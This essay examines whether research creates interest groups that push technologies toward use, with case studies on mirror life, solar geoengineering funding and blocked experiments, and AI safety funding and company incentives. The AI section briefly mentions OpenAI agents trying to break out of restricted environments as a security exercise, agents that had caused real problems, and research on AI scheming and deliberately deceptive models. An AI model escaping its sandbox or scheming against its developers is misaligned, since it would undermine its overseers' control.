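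Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

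In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). On 12 December 2024, a group of scientists published a 299-page report on the risks of mirror bacteria. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they asked funders not to support mirror life research and asked scientists to pause it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of them had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it. One was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota.

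The scientists argue that living things defend themselves largely by recognising the shapes of molecules. An immune system might therefore fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail against it, as might many antibiotics. Slides for a National Academies (2025) discussion describe a possible risk to a substantial fraction of multicellular life. Nobody has tested this, because no mirror bacterium exists. Common Dreams quotes the scientists' conclusion that mirror organisms "should not be created", even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

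The group reached this conclusion by bringing together specialists in fields such as immunology, ecology and synthetic biology to review what scientists already knew. A 1992 letter in *Science*, cited in *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) to a National Academies workshop, had already warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from ordinary life and that scientists should think about this before starting. The National Science Foundation awarded its grants 27 years after that letter. A funder who wants to know whether a technology is too dangerous may therefore learn more by paying outside experts to examine the idea than by paying enthusiasts to build it.

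Several American funders have said that they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. The 2024 group does not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service reported that the European Union and China had also shown interest in the field, but it could not verify how much they had spent.

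Official bodies have mostly held discussions. In September 2025 the National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the 2024 group organises meetings. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarises what participants said about the risks, the benefits and ways to govern the technical steps leading to a mirror bacterium. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, goes further and recommends that the United States commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. It also recommends starting on legislation and treaties now because these take a long time.

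Most of the dissent has been about how far restrictions should go. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a mirror organism is still a long way off and that research on mirror molecules should continue. The 2024 group did not want to stop all work on such molecules either. But the National Academies slides include proposals to govern enabling technologies and to consider monitoring purchases of short strands of mirror-image genetic material. Those proposals could reasonably worry a chemist with no interest in mirror bacteria. Scientists also disagree about how well a mirror bacterium could survive, since it would have trouble digesting much of the food around it.

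The field gave up little by stopping. The two American grants together came to less than one percent of Livermore's proposed budget for 1984 alone. No company was selling mirror cells, and the scientists could go back to making ordinary synthetic cells. They also thought mirror life was impossible with current technology and would take a lot of time and money to create. Their decision is good evidence that scientists will give up a technology while few people depend on it, but little evidence of what they would do after 30 years, with thousands of jobs at stake.

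A warning can also create a small constituency. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund exists because people think mirror life is dangerous, so its staff have some interest in keeping that danger prominent. That is a reason to have people outside the fund check the argument, though it doesn't make the staff wrong.

### Lists of technologies not pursued

Three cases can't show how often research leads people to give up a technology. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, partly to learn whether people could hold back dangerous AI. The list includes technologies that people delayed, chose not to pursue, or abandoned after developing them, whether they acted alone, by agreement or under outside pressure. He cautions that many of the cases need much more investigation and that he rated the strength of the restraint subjectively.

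Maas explains some of these cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Treaties ended weather-control programmes from the Vietnam War era, and conflicts of interest among the French elite doomed hovertrains. He attributes other cases to cost, bureaucratic infighting or concern about risks. He does not attribute any of his examples to a particular research finding, though some of the concern about risks presumably came from research.

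It can be hard to tell why a technology was abandoned, even when the case is well documented. Maas attributes the end of work on nuclear-powered aircraft to risk and cost, whereas Kennedy had stressed that a useful one was still far off.

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower rule in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which collects cases where someone seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. A case qualifies for the main list only if concerns such as ethics or harm to distant people outweighed the incentive, rather than an immediate downside for whoever was deciding. The group has investigated three of these cases.

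| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that became national, and warning events |
| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards with lopsided incentives, which slow medical research |

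Research findings did not decide any of the three cases. With geoengineering, opposition held back the experiments themselves, so scientists had less chance to find anything.

Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a better candidate, and AI Impacts lists them among the cases it has not investigated. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would destroy ozone, and in 1987, after scientists had discovered a large seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica, governments agreed to restrict them. Those governments had much better evidence about ozone than Congress had when it stopped the supersonic airliner. But companies had already been selling the gases for decades, so the research helped end their use rather than prevent it.

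Zero out of three is also misleading, because AI Impacts' rule excludes the most common kind of finding that rules out a technology. When a drug fails a trial, the company no longer has a large incentive to sell it, so the drug would not qualify for the list. A list limited to technologies that stayed tempting will mostly contain cases where something other than a disappointing result held people back.

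Even when research clearly found a problem, the technology might have gone unused without that finding. Maas warns against assuming that an abandoned technology was never viable, because that makes restraint look rarer than it is. The opposite mistake is to credit research with preventing something that was unlikely to happen anyway. Planktos ran out of money, and nobody yet knows how to make a mirror cell. Chariot probably had a reasonable chance of going ahead, even though the harbour had no customers, because in 1960 the AEC was still aiming to set off the explosions in spring 1962. For mirror life, any estimate of the chance of use depends on guesses about what scientists will be able and want to build a decade or more from now.

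## The record of solar geoengineering research

When Jamieson warned in 1996 that researchers could become an interest group for climate engineering, the field hardly existed. Thirty years later it has institutes, companies and conferences, but nobody has deployed solar geoengineering at full scale. The field had very little money for most of those years, which weakens the lack of deployment as evidence against a slippery slope. Two of its largest funding sources, the British government's main programme and the investors in the company Stardust Solutions, only became important after 2022.

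### Who pays for the research

SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* ranks funders by what they have spent and committed. SRM360 is a website about the field, named after "sunlight reflection methods", another term for solar geoengineering. It discloses that its board includes people from two of the organisations it covers.

| Funder | Type | Spent and committed |
|---|---|---|
| Stardust's investors | Commercial | $75.0 million |
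| UK government | Government | $64.2 million |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | Philanthropy | $50.0 million |
| Simons Foundation | Philanthropy | $50.0 million |
| US government | Government | $26.5 million |
| Australian government | Government | $22.6 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy | $16.7 million |
| LAD Climate Fund | Philanthropy | $10.1 million |
| German government | Government | $10.1 million |
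| Bill Gates | Philanthropy | $9.7 million |

These ten total about $335 million. Philanthropies have provided 41 percent, governments 37 percent and Stardust's investors 22 percent. The field is still small. The American government spent more than twice as much on its supersonic airliner before Congress stopped it, even without adjusting for inflation.

Britain accounts for 94 percent of the money governments have committed to solar geoengineering research for 2026 onwards. Most of it comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has budgeted £56.8 million for 22 "climate cooling" projects. The US government has committed less than $400,000 for the coming years. A change in British policy could therefore remove most of the field's future public funding.

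Many researchers could cope if solar geoengineering research ended. The vast majority of the research has used computer models, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. Climate modellers can usually go back to studying the climate. The University of Chicago's Climate Systems Engineering initiative is harder to undo because the university's president has backed ten permanent faculty posts. But the initiative, led by the physicist David Keith, also studies carbon removal and ways to intervene in glaciers. Reflective, a non-profit that wants to "radically accelerate" research, has fewer alternatives because it concentrates on stratospheric aerosols. Its funding rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $7.6 million in 2026, according to SRM360.

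People in the field openly press for it to grow. More than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met in Reykjavik in October 2026. The organisers' announcement, in SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*, set a goal of increasing the field's money and workforce "by orders of magnitude" by 2035. Joshua Elliott, who directs the philanthropic initiative behind the summit, told Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) that the world had passed every reasonable threshold for a safe climate future under its existing approach. Someone who believes that would want more research whether or not their salary depended on it. Heatmap also found the field deeply divided over deployment, so support for expanding the field did not imply support for using the technology.

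### What investors need

Stardust is developing reflective particles and the equipment to spray and monitor them in the stratosphere. It plans to earn money from government contracts for global deployment, and SRM360 reports that the company wants to be able to deploy by the end of the decade.

Hiar (2025) interviewed some of Stardust's investors for *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*. Finn Murphy, who invested more than $1 million, thinks the company could be worth tens of billions of dollars. He also said it would be "definitely better if we lost all our money" because the world had not needed the technology. Ryan Orbuch of Lowercarbon Capital said his firm would see a return only if Stardust found a customer able to support many years of deployment.

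Stardust's investors don't necessarily expect deployment, because a large enough payoff can justify funding a long shot. Suppose the company would be worth $10 billion if a government hired it and nothing otherwise. Ignoring the founders' shares and any further costs, investors who put in $75 million would break even if the chance of a contract were only 0.75 percent. But once they have invested, each extra percentage point of probability is worth $100 million to them, more than their entire investment, so they have a strong reason to pay for lobbying.

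Scientists on public grants get the same salary whether a simulation makes aerosols look safe or dangerous. They may fear a result bad enough to end the field and hope for one interesting enough to justify another grant. Their income depends on the research continuing, whereas Stardust's investors need it to lead to a sale.

The two kinds of money mix. ARIA takes no equity in geoengineering companies, but it has awarded $4.41 million to Arctic Reflections, a Dutch company that wants to thicken sea ice. The award was more than four times what the company had raised before. Stardust pays some university researchers. It told SRM360 that it had relationships with more than two dozen organisations but did not disclose how much it gave them. Stardust would gain from deployment, though the researchers it pays may not gain directly.

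Stardust has also begun to lobby for its technology in Washington. According to Hiar and Mathiesen (2025), in *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*, the company hired the law firm Holland & Knight early in 2025. The law required Holland & Knight to disclose the lobbying, but it failed to do so and blamed a clerical error. One of Stardust's aims is to get governments to decide how they would regulate the technology. The company says it welcomes regulation, and may well mean it, but it would also struggle to win a government contract without clear rules.

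The startup Stardust, which has raised $60 million to test sun-reflecting technology, is the best evidence in the field that a constituency is pressing for use, although its founders did not come from geoengineering research. Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, reports that two of them are nuclear physicists who met at an Israeli national laboratory and the third is a particle physicist. E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* reports that even advocates of studying the technology questioned the company's approach.

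Yuri Izrael, a prominent academic climate scientist in Russia who doubted that humans were causing climate change, also urged Vladimir Putin to consider solar geoengineering. In 2008 his team released sulphate particles from army vehicles to measure their effect on sunlight. Scientists elsewhere quickly disowned the experiment, and Russia has not deployed the technology.

A market for cooling requires more than a company that wants to sell it. Make Sunsets, an American company, releases balloons containing sulphates and sells "cooling credits" to people and firms. The investment bank Jefferies judged such a market unlikely to be viable in 2024, partly because carbon dioxide warms the planet for far longer than sulphate cools it. Kloosterman (2026) reported in December, in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, that the company had 13 months of cash left.

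### What experts expect

*'Slippery slope' or 'uphill struggle'?* (Bellamy and Healey, 2018) describes a one-day workshop in London where 16 participants imagined the next 20 years of climate engineering. The participants came from universities, government, industry and campaign groups, mostly in Britain. They worked in four groups, each of which wrote a story about two technologies. Two of the groups considered stratospheric aerosols.

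Both of those groups saw serious obstacles, including damage to farming, disputes over compensation and the danger of stopping suddenly. One group thought these were enough to rule aerosols out, and doubted that anyone would ever use them. The other thought further research would increase uncertainty instead of knowledge. Because every technology faced so many difficulties, Bellamy and Healey concluded that governments should see climate engineering as more of an "uphill struggle" than a slippery slope, and should do more to encourage research.

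A technology can face an uphill struggle and still be on a slippery slope, if research makes its obstacles easier to overcome. In one group's story about marine cloud brightening (spraying sea salt into low clouds so that they reflect more sunlight), promising results drove the technology forward, roughly as people who worry about a slippery slope expect. Bellamy and Healey said that nobody should dismiss this worry. Their evidence was also limited to informed guesses that a few people made on one day. The groups named only government funding as a policy to encourage research on reflecting sunlight, but by 2026 Stardust's investors had put in more money than any single government.

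The group that ruled out aerosols still expected research on them to continue, and thought perhaps it should. If they were right, the field could go on for decades, as missile-defence research did, without anyone using its main technology.

More recently, the magazine New Scientist surveyed 120 contributors to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change about solar geoengineering, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *IPCC opinions on solar geoengineering*. SRM360's *Experts weigh in on SRM* reports that 66 percent expected a country or private group to attempt large-scale deployment this century, and 9 percent did not. But only 21 percent agreed that the world should consider deployment if warming was certain to pass 2°C, while 64 percent disagreed.

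So most of these experts expect an attempt at something they don't want governments even to consider. They made this forecast while research was under way, and it therefore doesn't estimate what would happen without research. They know a lot about the climate, but most of them probably don't depend on geoengineering funding. Someone would have to ask the same questions of people who do to find out whether a stake in the field changes views on deployment.

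Joining the field can also be professionally risky. One in ten respondents said they had avoided geoengineering research to protect their reputation, according to SRM360. ARC's *Observations from the climate stabilization field*, a post by the philanthropic initiative that Elliott directs, says many people support the research privately but keep quiet to protect their careers. These concerns probably keep the constituency smaller than its funding would suggest, and may mean that the people who do join are unusually committed.

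### Why the outdoor experiments stopped

Most of the planned experiments would have released very little material. The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) would have sprayed water from a balloon. SCoPEx, a Harvard project led by Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch, would have released between 100 grams and a couple of kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measured how it spread. In 2024, a University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from the deck of a docked aircraft carrier in Alameda, California.

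The SCoPEx team first planned to fly from Tucson, Arizona, then moved the flight to northern Sweden, partly because the pandemic had made scheduling difficult. The flight, planned for 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* describes objections from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and from Swedish environmentalists, who feared a slippery slope to deployment. The project's advisory committee wanted public discussions first. When it did not recommend going ahead, the Swedish Space Corporation canceled the flight. Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024.

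Alameda stopped the test partway through, and the city council then voted unanimously to reject it. Residents worried about their health and complained that the scientists had avoided public scrutiny until everything was in place. The scientists replied that every expert consulted had found the salt spray safe.

Opposition rather than scientific results stopped both experiments. SCoPEx never flew, so it produced no particle measurements that could have counted against the technology. No one had found that the Alameda spray was harmful or would fail to brighten clouds.

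Keith has offered almost opposite explanations for the two failures. He thinks the Harvard team was too open with journalists, which led to far too much press coverage, and that the Alameda team may have reacted by being too secretive. He could be right about both, but if openness and secrecy both failed, opponents probably objected to more than how the scientists communicated.

SPICE is a less clear case. Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022) explain in *Taking it outside* that its scientists had to satisfy a panel on five technical and social criteria before they could run the test. The scientists called it off before the panel had finished. They say they stopped because they learned late that people in the project had applied for a patent on part of the delivery system. The ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, attributes the cancellation to its own pressure.

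Low and colleagues screened 44 experiments in solar geoengineering and carbon removal, and compared 21 of them to see who had opposed them and why. They found that a small network of environmental groups had developed a strategy that it could reuse against new experiments. The groups warn of a slippery slope and local harm, point out that nobody has consented, cite a United Nations "moratorium" and press the host government to protect its reputation. (The moratorium is a voluntary decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity.)

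Experiments that involved similar physics but were not presented as geoengineering met less opposition. In 2011 American scientists released particles off the coast of California to study how clouds respond, and described the work as atmospheric science. Campaigners did not oppose it, although other scientists later said it was relevant to geoengineering. In 2020 an Australian team tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef and presented the test as a way to protect coral. The government and the area's Indigenous custodian gave permission, and environmental groups objected only after the test.

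Changing the justification for a technology can be a sign of momentum, but Low and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether scientists choose a label to avoid opposition or because it describes their work. Protecting a reef, for example, is a real reason to brighten clouds. The comparison also can't show how often experiments meet opposition, because Low and colleagues deliberately chose many controversial ones and relied mainly on secondary sources.

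The histories of missile accuracy and solar geoengineering suggest that warnings about a slippery slope can help prevent one. Missile accuracy improved partly because people who disliked the trend assumed they could not stop it. Opponents of geoengineering thought they could stop deployment if they acted early, and they blocked several experiments. If deployment never happens, it will be hard to tell whether their fears were exaggerated or their campaign worked.

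### Long and Scott's remedies

In a 2013 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Jane Long and Dane Scott named four motives that could distort decisions about geoengineering: fortune, fear, fame and fanaticism.

On fortune, they worried that a company with a contract to cool the planet would want the contract to continue. They compared this with California's old rule that companies had to dig up soil contaminated by leaking petrol tanks. When researchers found that soil bacteria would eventually consume the petrol, the companies that made money from digging fought to keep the rule. Fear of losing face or funding can make scientists hide bad results, and an institute that studied only geoengineering would have a particular reason to overstate its benefits. The inventors of an idea usually know the most about it, but fame can tempt them to lose perspective.

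Fanaticism can motivate opponents of geoengineering as well as supporters. Long and Scott had in mind free-market enthusiasts who see geoengineering as an alternative to regulating emissions, and environmental groups that reject all research on principle. Fanaticism does not depend on research funding, so changing how research is funded would do little to reduce it.

Several of their remedies have now had at least a partial trial:

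- **Public funding.** They wanted elected officials to be accountable for the research, and thought public money would fill a gap that private money had been filling. Britain has provided a good deal, but this did not keep venture capital out.
- **No patents.** Members of the SPICE and SCoPEx teams have rejected patenting. Stardust is seeking patents on its particles, according to Heatmap, and nothing obliges it to follow the academics' example.
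- **Rewards for negative results.** ARIA requires the researchers it funds to publish everything, including results that rule an approach out. This makes bad news harder to bury, but Long and Scott also wanted institutions to celebrate it, so that it would help a scientist's career.
- **Institutions that study many options.** Chicago's initiative does this to some extent. Australia's reef programme goes further, because cloud brightening is only one of many ways it might help coral.

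The reef programme is an encouraging example. SRM360 reports that the programme is giving no new support to research on cloud brightening, though the reason may have nothing to do with the results. The programme can drop this option and carry on, whereas Stardust would have to find another business. Stardust's position is closer to that of a small company with one candidate drug.

Long and Scott also wanted independent advisory boards. SCoPEx had one, and its advice helped to stop the flight, so advisers can restrain a project even when its leaders disagree with them. The American Geophysical Union and its partners have since announced a shared platform for overseeing solar geoengineering research (AGU, 2026). Universities can join such a scheme most easily, since they already answer to funders and ethics committees. Stardust built a team of 25 people with almost no outside oversight, according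 to Politico's *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun*. It kept its particles secret until May 2026, when it described them in six studies that it planned to submit for peer review (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*).

The American public seems to share Long and Scott's preference for public institutions. Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,076 people for *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* and found a strong preference for basing the research in universities, but also more opposition to the research than support for it.

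### Ending the research or limiting it

Jennie Stephens, who studies climate justice, objects to the research partly because of who controls it. In 2020, she and Kevin Surprise argued that a small group at elite institutions was advancing solar geoengineering with money from very rich donors, and that the research would concentrate power further. The list of funders gives her some support, since two foundations built on hedge-fund fortunes have provided $100 million between them. Researchers in poorer countries have received much less, and their main funder, the Degrees Initiative, has spent or committed $8.2 million across 27 countries. Her objection would apply even if nobody lobbied for deployment, because donors can shape a technology by choosing which questions scientists study.

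The geographer Mike Hulme argues in *The false promises of polar geoengineering (research)* (2025) that supporters misunderstand what research can settle. He thinks better science won't reconcile people who disagree about values or about who should control the climate, so research won't make the decision any less political. He is right if the technology works roughly as promised, but a finding that aerosols would badly disrupt rainfall could change the minds of people with very different values.

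Hulme has signed a proposed international non-use agreement, which would ban public funding, outdoor experiments, patents, deployment and support from international institutions. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, a post based on discussions among the agreement's supporters, Hulme asks why advocates of research were surprised that Stardust raised money. The question is fair, because years of published research made the idea more credible and gave any company a place to start. But ending public funding alone would make the problem worse, since it would raise the share of Stardust's investors in the total from the largest funders from 22 to 35 percent. The bans on patents and outdoor experiments would restrain the company much more, if governments enforced them.

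Supporters of research answer, as Legal Planet did, that ignorance is dangerous too. Keith's team wanted to fly SCoPEx because nobody knew how well computer models matched the real stratosphere. The climate scientist Katharine Ricke adds that most models assume more international cooperation than is likely, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if several countries acted separately. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, makes a similar argument for finishing the engineering. He says the worst outcome would be for governments to decide in ten years that they need the technology and find that it isn't ready. This is a better argument for studying the risks than for building the equipment, because having the equipment ready also makes a hasty decision easier to carry out.

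Edward Parson, an environmental law scholar, and Keith suggested a compromise in *Science* in 2013. Governments would allow experiments below a very small size, ban interventions above a much larger size, and work out rules for anything in between. This would let scientists check their models while making it harder for research to turn gradually into use. It would not prevent a lobby from forming around small experiments and then asking governments to lift the ban.

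The European Union has since taken a similar position. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026) reports that its Council called in 2026 for a moratorium on deployment that would not cover research. So at least some governments are trying to keep research and deployment separate, which Gardiner doubted was possible. They have not yet had to turn down a finished system from a company that says it is ready to deploy. One company, Stardust, is looking for its first contracts in the United States.

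## AI safety research: who funds it and what its researchers have pushed for

Stardust has not yet sold its technology for cooling the planet, but AI companies already earn billions of dollars from the systems that safety researchers study. There would be strong pressure to deploy AI even if nobody funded safety research. Whether safety researchers add to that pressure depends on what they need to keep working. Some need AI companies to prosper, some need people to stay worried about the risks, and some need companies to let them examine new models. These needs can conflict, since a frightening test result may help a researcher who relies on public concern and hurt one who owns shares in the company.

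### What safety researchers depend on

AI companies usually pay their safety researchers partly in shares, which probably affect the researchers' incentives more than their salaries do. A researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would earn the same salary if the company held back a model for six months, but the delay could make their shares worth less. In August 2026 Anthropic was aiming to list on the stock market at a valuation of $2 trillion, and Fortune (2026) described its leaders as concerned about what so much money might do to its more than 2,500 employees. Interviewers were reportedly asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero.

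Safety researchers at AI companies depend financially more on the AI industry than on safety work. If their company closed their team, many of them could take an engineering job there, but a collapse in demand for AI would threaten both their jobs and the value of their shares.

Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research rely mainly on donors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, US government agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Most of these groups therefore turn to people who fear advanced AI, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar. These donors would probably keep giving through a year-long pause in AI development if they still thought AI was dangerous. But a nonprofit that tests the newest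 models also needs companies to build them and allow the tests.

Relying on donors who worry about AI can bias research toward finding danger. A paper described in Transformer compares studies of "scheming" by AI systems with research on ape language from 50 years ago, and warns that a tight-knit group of concerned researchers may read too much into apparently rogue behaviour. Such a bias would be a reason to check the group's results carefully, but it would push against deployment.

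Academics have the most freedom to change what they study, but they have much less money. The average computer science doctoral student receives roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and no university can afford to train a leading model, which took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025. Some academics therefore feel their work matters less without access to the companies' models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

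Government institutes are publicly funded, so they need politicians to stay interested. They also need companies' cooperation to examine unreleased models where the law gives them no right to do so. Their staff often come from the same small field. Paul Christiano, the head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked at OpenAI and later founded a research nonprofit. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, began as a project there.

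### How much money there is

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory updated in mid-2026, estimates how much each of the main philanthropic funders gives to AI safety. The table shows the larger funders.

| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
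| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None | $20 million |

These seven funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.77 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, assumes that it would give as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The totals may also count some money twice, because funders give to one another. Transformer gives a much lower figure for Coefficient, just over $205 million since January 2024, but the bulletin also counts grants from a second Coefficient fund. The bulletin leaves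 out government institutes and the companies' own safety teams, so its totals do not cover all spending on AI safety.

Between 14 and 80 percent of this money depends on AI companies, according to how strictly one defines dependence. The lower figure is the OpenAI Foundation's share of the total expected for 2026. The higher figure includes every funder whose main backers have invested in an AI company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also took part. Their organisations, together with the OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons, expected to give $1.42 billion of the $1.77 billion.

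The higher figure overstates dependence, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and could keep giving if Anthropic failed. These investors may also have sold or given away some of their shares since 2021. But some of Longview's donors may hold shares in AI companies too, and donors can care about the value of an investment even if they don't need the money.

Individual nonprofits often mix these sources. FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters, along with a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. A group with several funders can risk offending one, though that protection is weaker if most funders own shares in the same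 company.

The field employs few people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on matters such as policy. One reader replied that the count was probably much too low because it missed dozens of organisations. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, also considers safety staffing inside the companies small, and calls their investment in safety roles a "rounding error" compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful.

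### What the companies spend

Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is five times what all seven funders expected to give to AI safety in the whole year. Anthropic's total operating costs for those six months were about $17 billion (revenue of $16.3 billion plus an operating loss of $693 million).

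Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $807 billion of computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, according to a New York Times count cited in The Indian Express. Some of these agreements are conditional, but according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, many either cannot be cancelled or require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computers. Its position is much like IG Farben's at Leuna. Once it has to pay for the machines anyway, it gains from selling AI at any price that covers its remaining costs.

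Other businesses also gain if Anthropic sells more. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with each of them. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. All of these groups would have a reason to press for continued deployment even if all safety grants ended.

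Safety researchers can therefore account for only a small part of the financial pressure to deploy AI. They could still have a large effect if they solved a problem that was keeping a product off the market, or if their presence persuaded people to trust a company they would otherwise have resisted.

### How safety research can help a company sell AI

The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method to make AI safer, but it also makes chatbots more helpful.

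Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for signs that companies favour research of this kind. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by subject:

- 31 were about improving human feedback.
- 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing internally.
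- 10 were about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs.
- 9 were about testing models for dangerous abilities.
- 11 covered everything else, including only one in which researchers deliberately created a deceptive model in order to study it.

None of the 80 was about dangers that arise when AI systems interact with one another, or about how to control a system that may be working against its developer.

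Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They expected companies to keep neglecting three subjects that served these purposes poorly: deliberately created examples of misbehaviour, interactions between AI systems, and new designs intended to be safe from the start. They suggested that governments, philanthropists and academics might have to pay for this work.

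This fits the worry that companies steer safety research toward things they can sell, but the evidence is limited. Companies don't publish all their research, and human feedback was an obvious subject for anyone interested in safety when chatbots were new. Interpretability had less obvious commercial value, yet it made up almost a quarter of the papers. Delaney and colleagues left the personal values of staff and leaders out of their analysis because they could not tell how these would affect the choice of subjects.

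The companies' priorities have since changed. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments to find and fix weaknesses. This falls under controlling untrusted systems, the subject on which the three companies had published nothing in the earlier period. OpenAI began this work after its agents had caused real problems, so the 2024 gaps may exist partly because such problems had not yet occurred.

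Donors and company leaders can also influence research outside the companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the field, gave a more cheerful account in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

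A safety team can also make its employer look more responsible than it is. The magazine Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", warning that their technology could be catastrophic and then reassuring people that they are the right ones to build it. Customers and regulators may relax when they see respected researchers working at a company, even if those researchers have little say. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told the magazine that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications, and that some people avoided projects they doubted they could publish. Another former employee, Jacob Hilton, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial concerns between 2018 and 2023, though he thought that would be harder now.

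People who defend working inside AI companies argue that someone who cares about safety should see what happens there. Safety researchers can talk every day with the engineers who build the models, and they can warn the public if the company does something reckless. They will also be there if its leaders become more receptive. These are good reasons to have safety staff, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a quiet team is influential or ignored.

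### When making AI safer makes release more likely

Safety research can lead to deployment without anyone lobbying for it, by fixing the fault that kept a product from being released. This could do harm, because a company that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the damage, so it may accept more risk than the public would.

Suppose a company releases a model if it thinks the chance of a serious accident is below 5 percent, whereas the public would want it below 1 percent. Without safety research, the chance is 8 percent and the company holds the model back. With it, the chance falls to 3 percent, so the company releases a model that is safer than before but still too dangerous for the public. If the research had lowered the chance to 0.5 percent, everyone would have gained. (These numbers are invented.)

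If competition would instead have led the company to release the model even at 8 percent, lowering the chance to 3 percent is a clear improvement. As with geoengineering, the value of the research depends a lot on what people would do without it. For AI in general, this second case seems more realistic, since companies were selling powerful systems long before anyone could explain how they worked. But a company may well hold back a particular model until its safety staff have fixed it, and in that case a partial fix could be worse than none.

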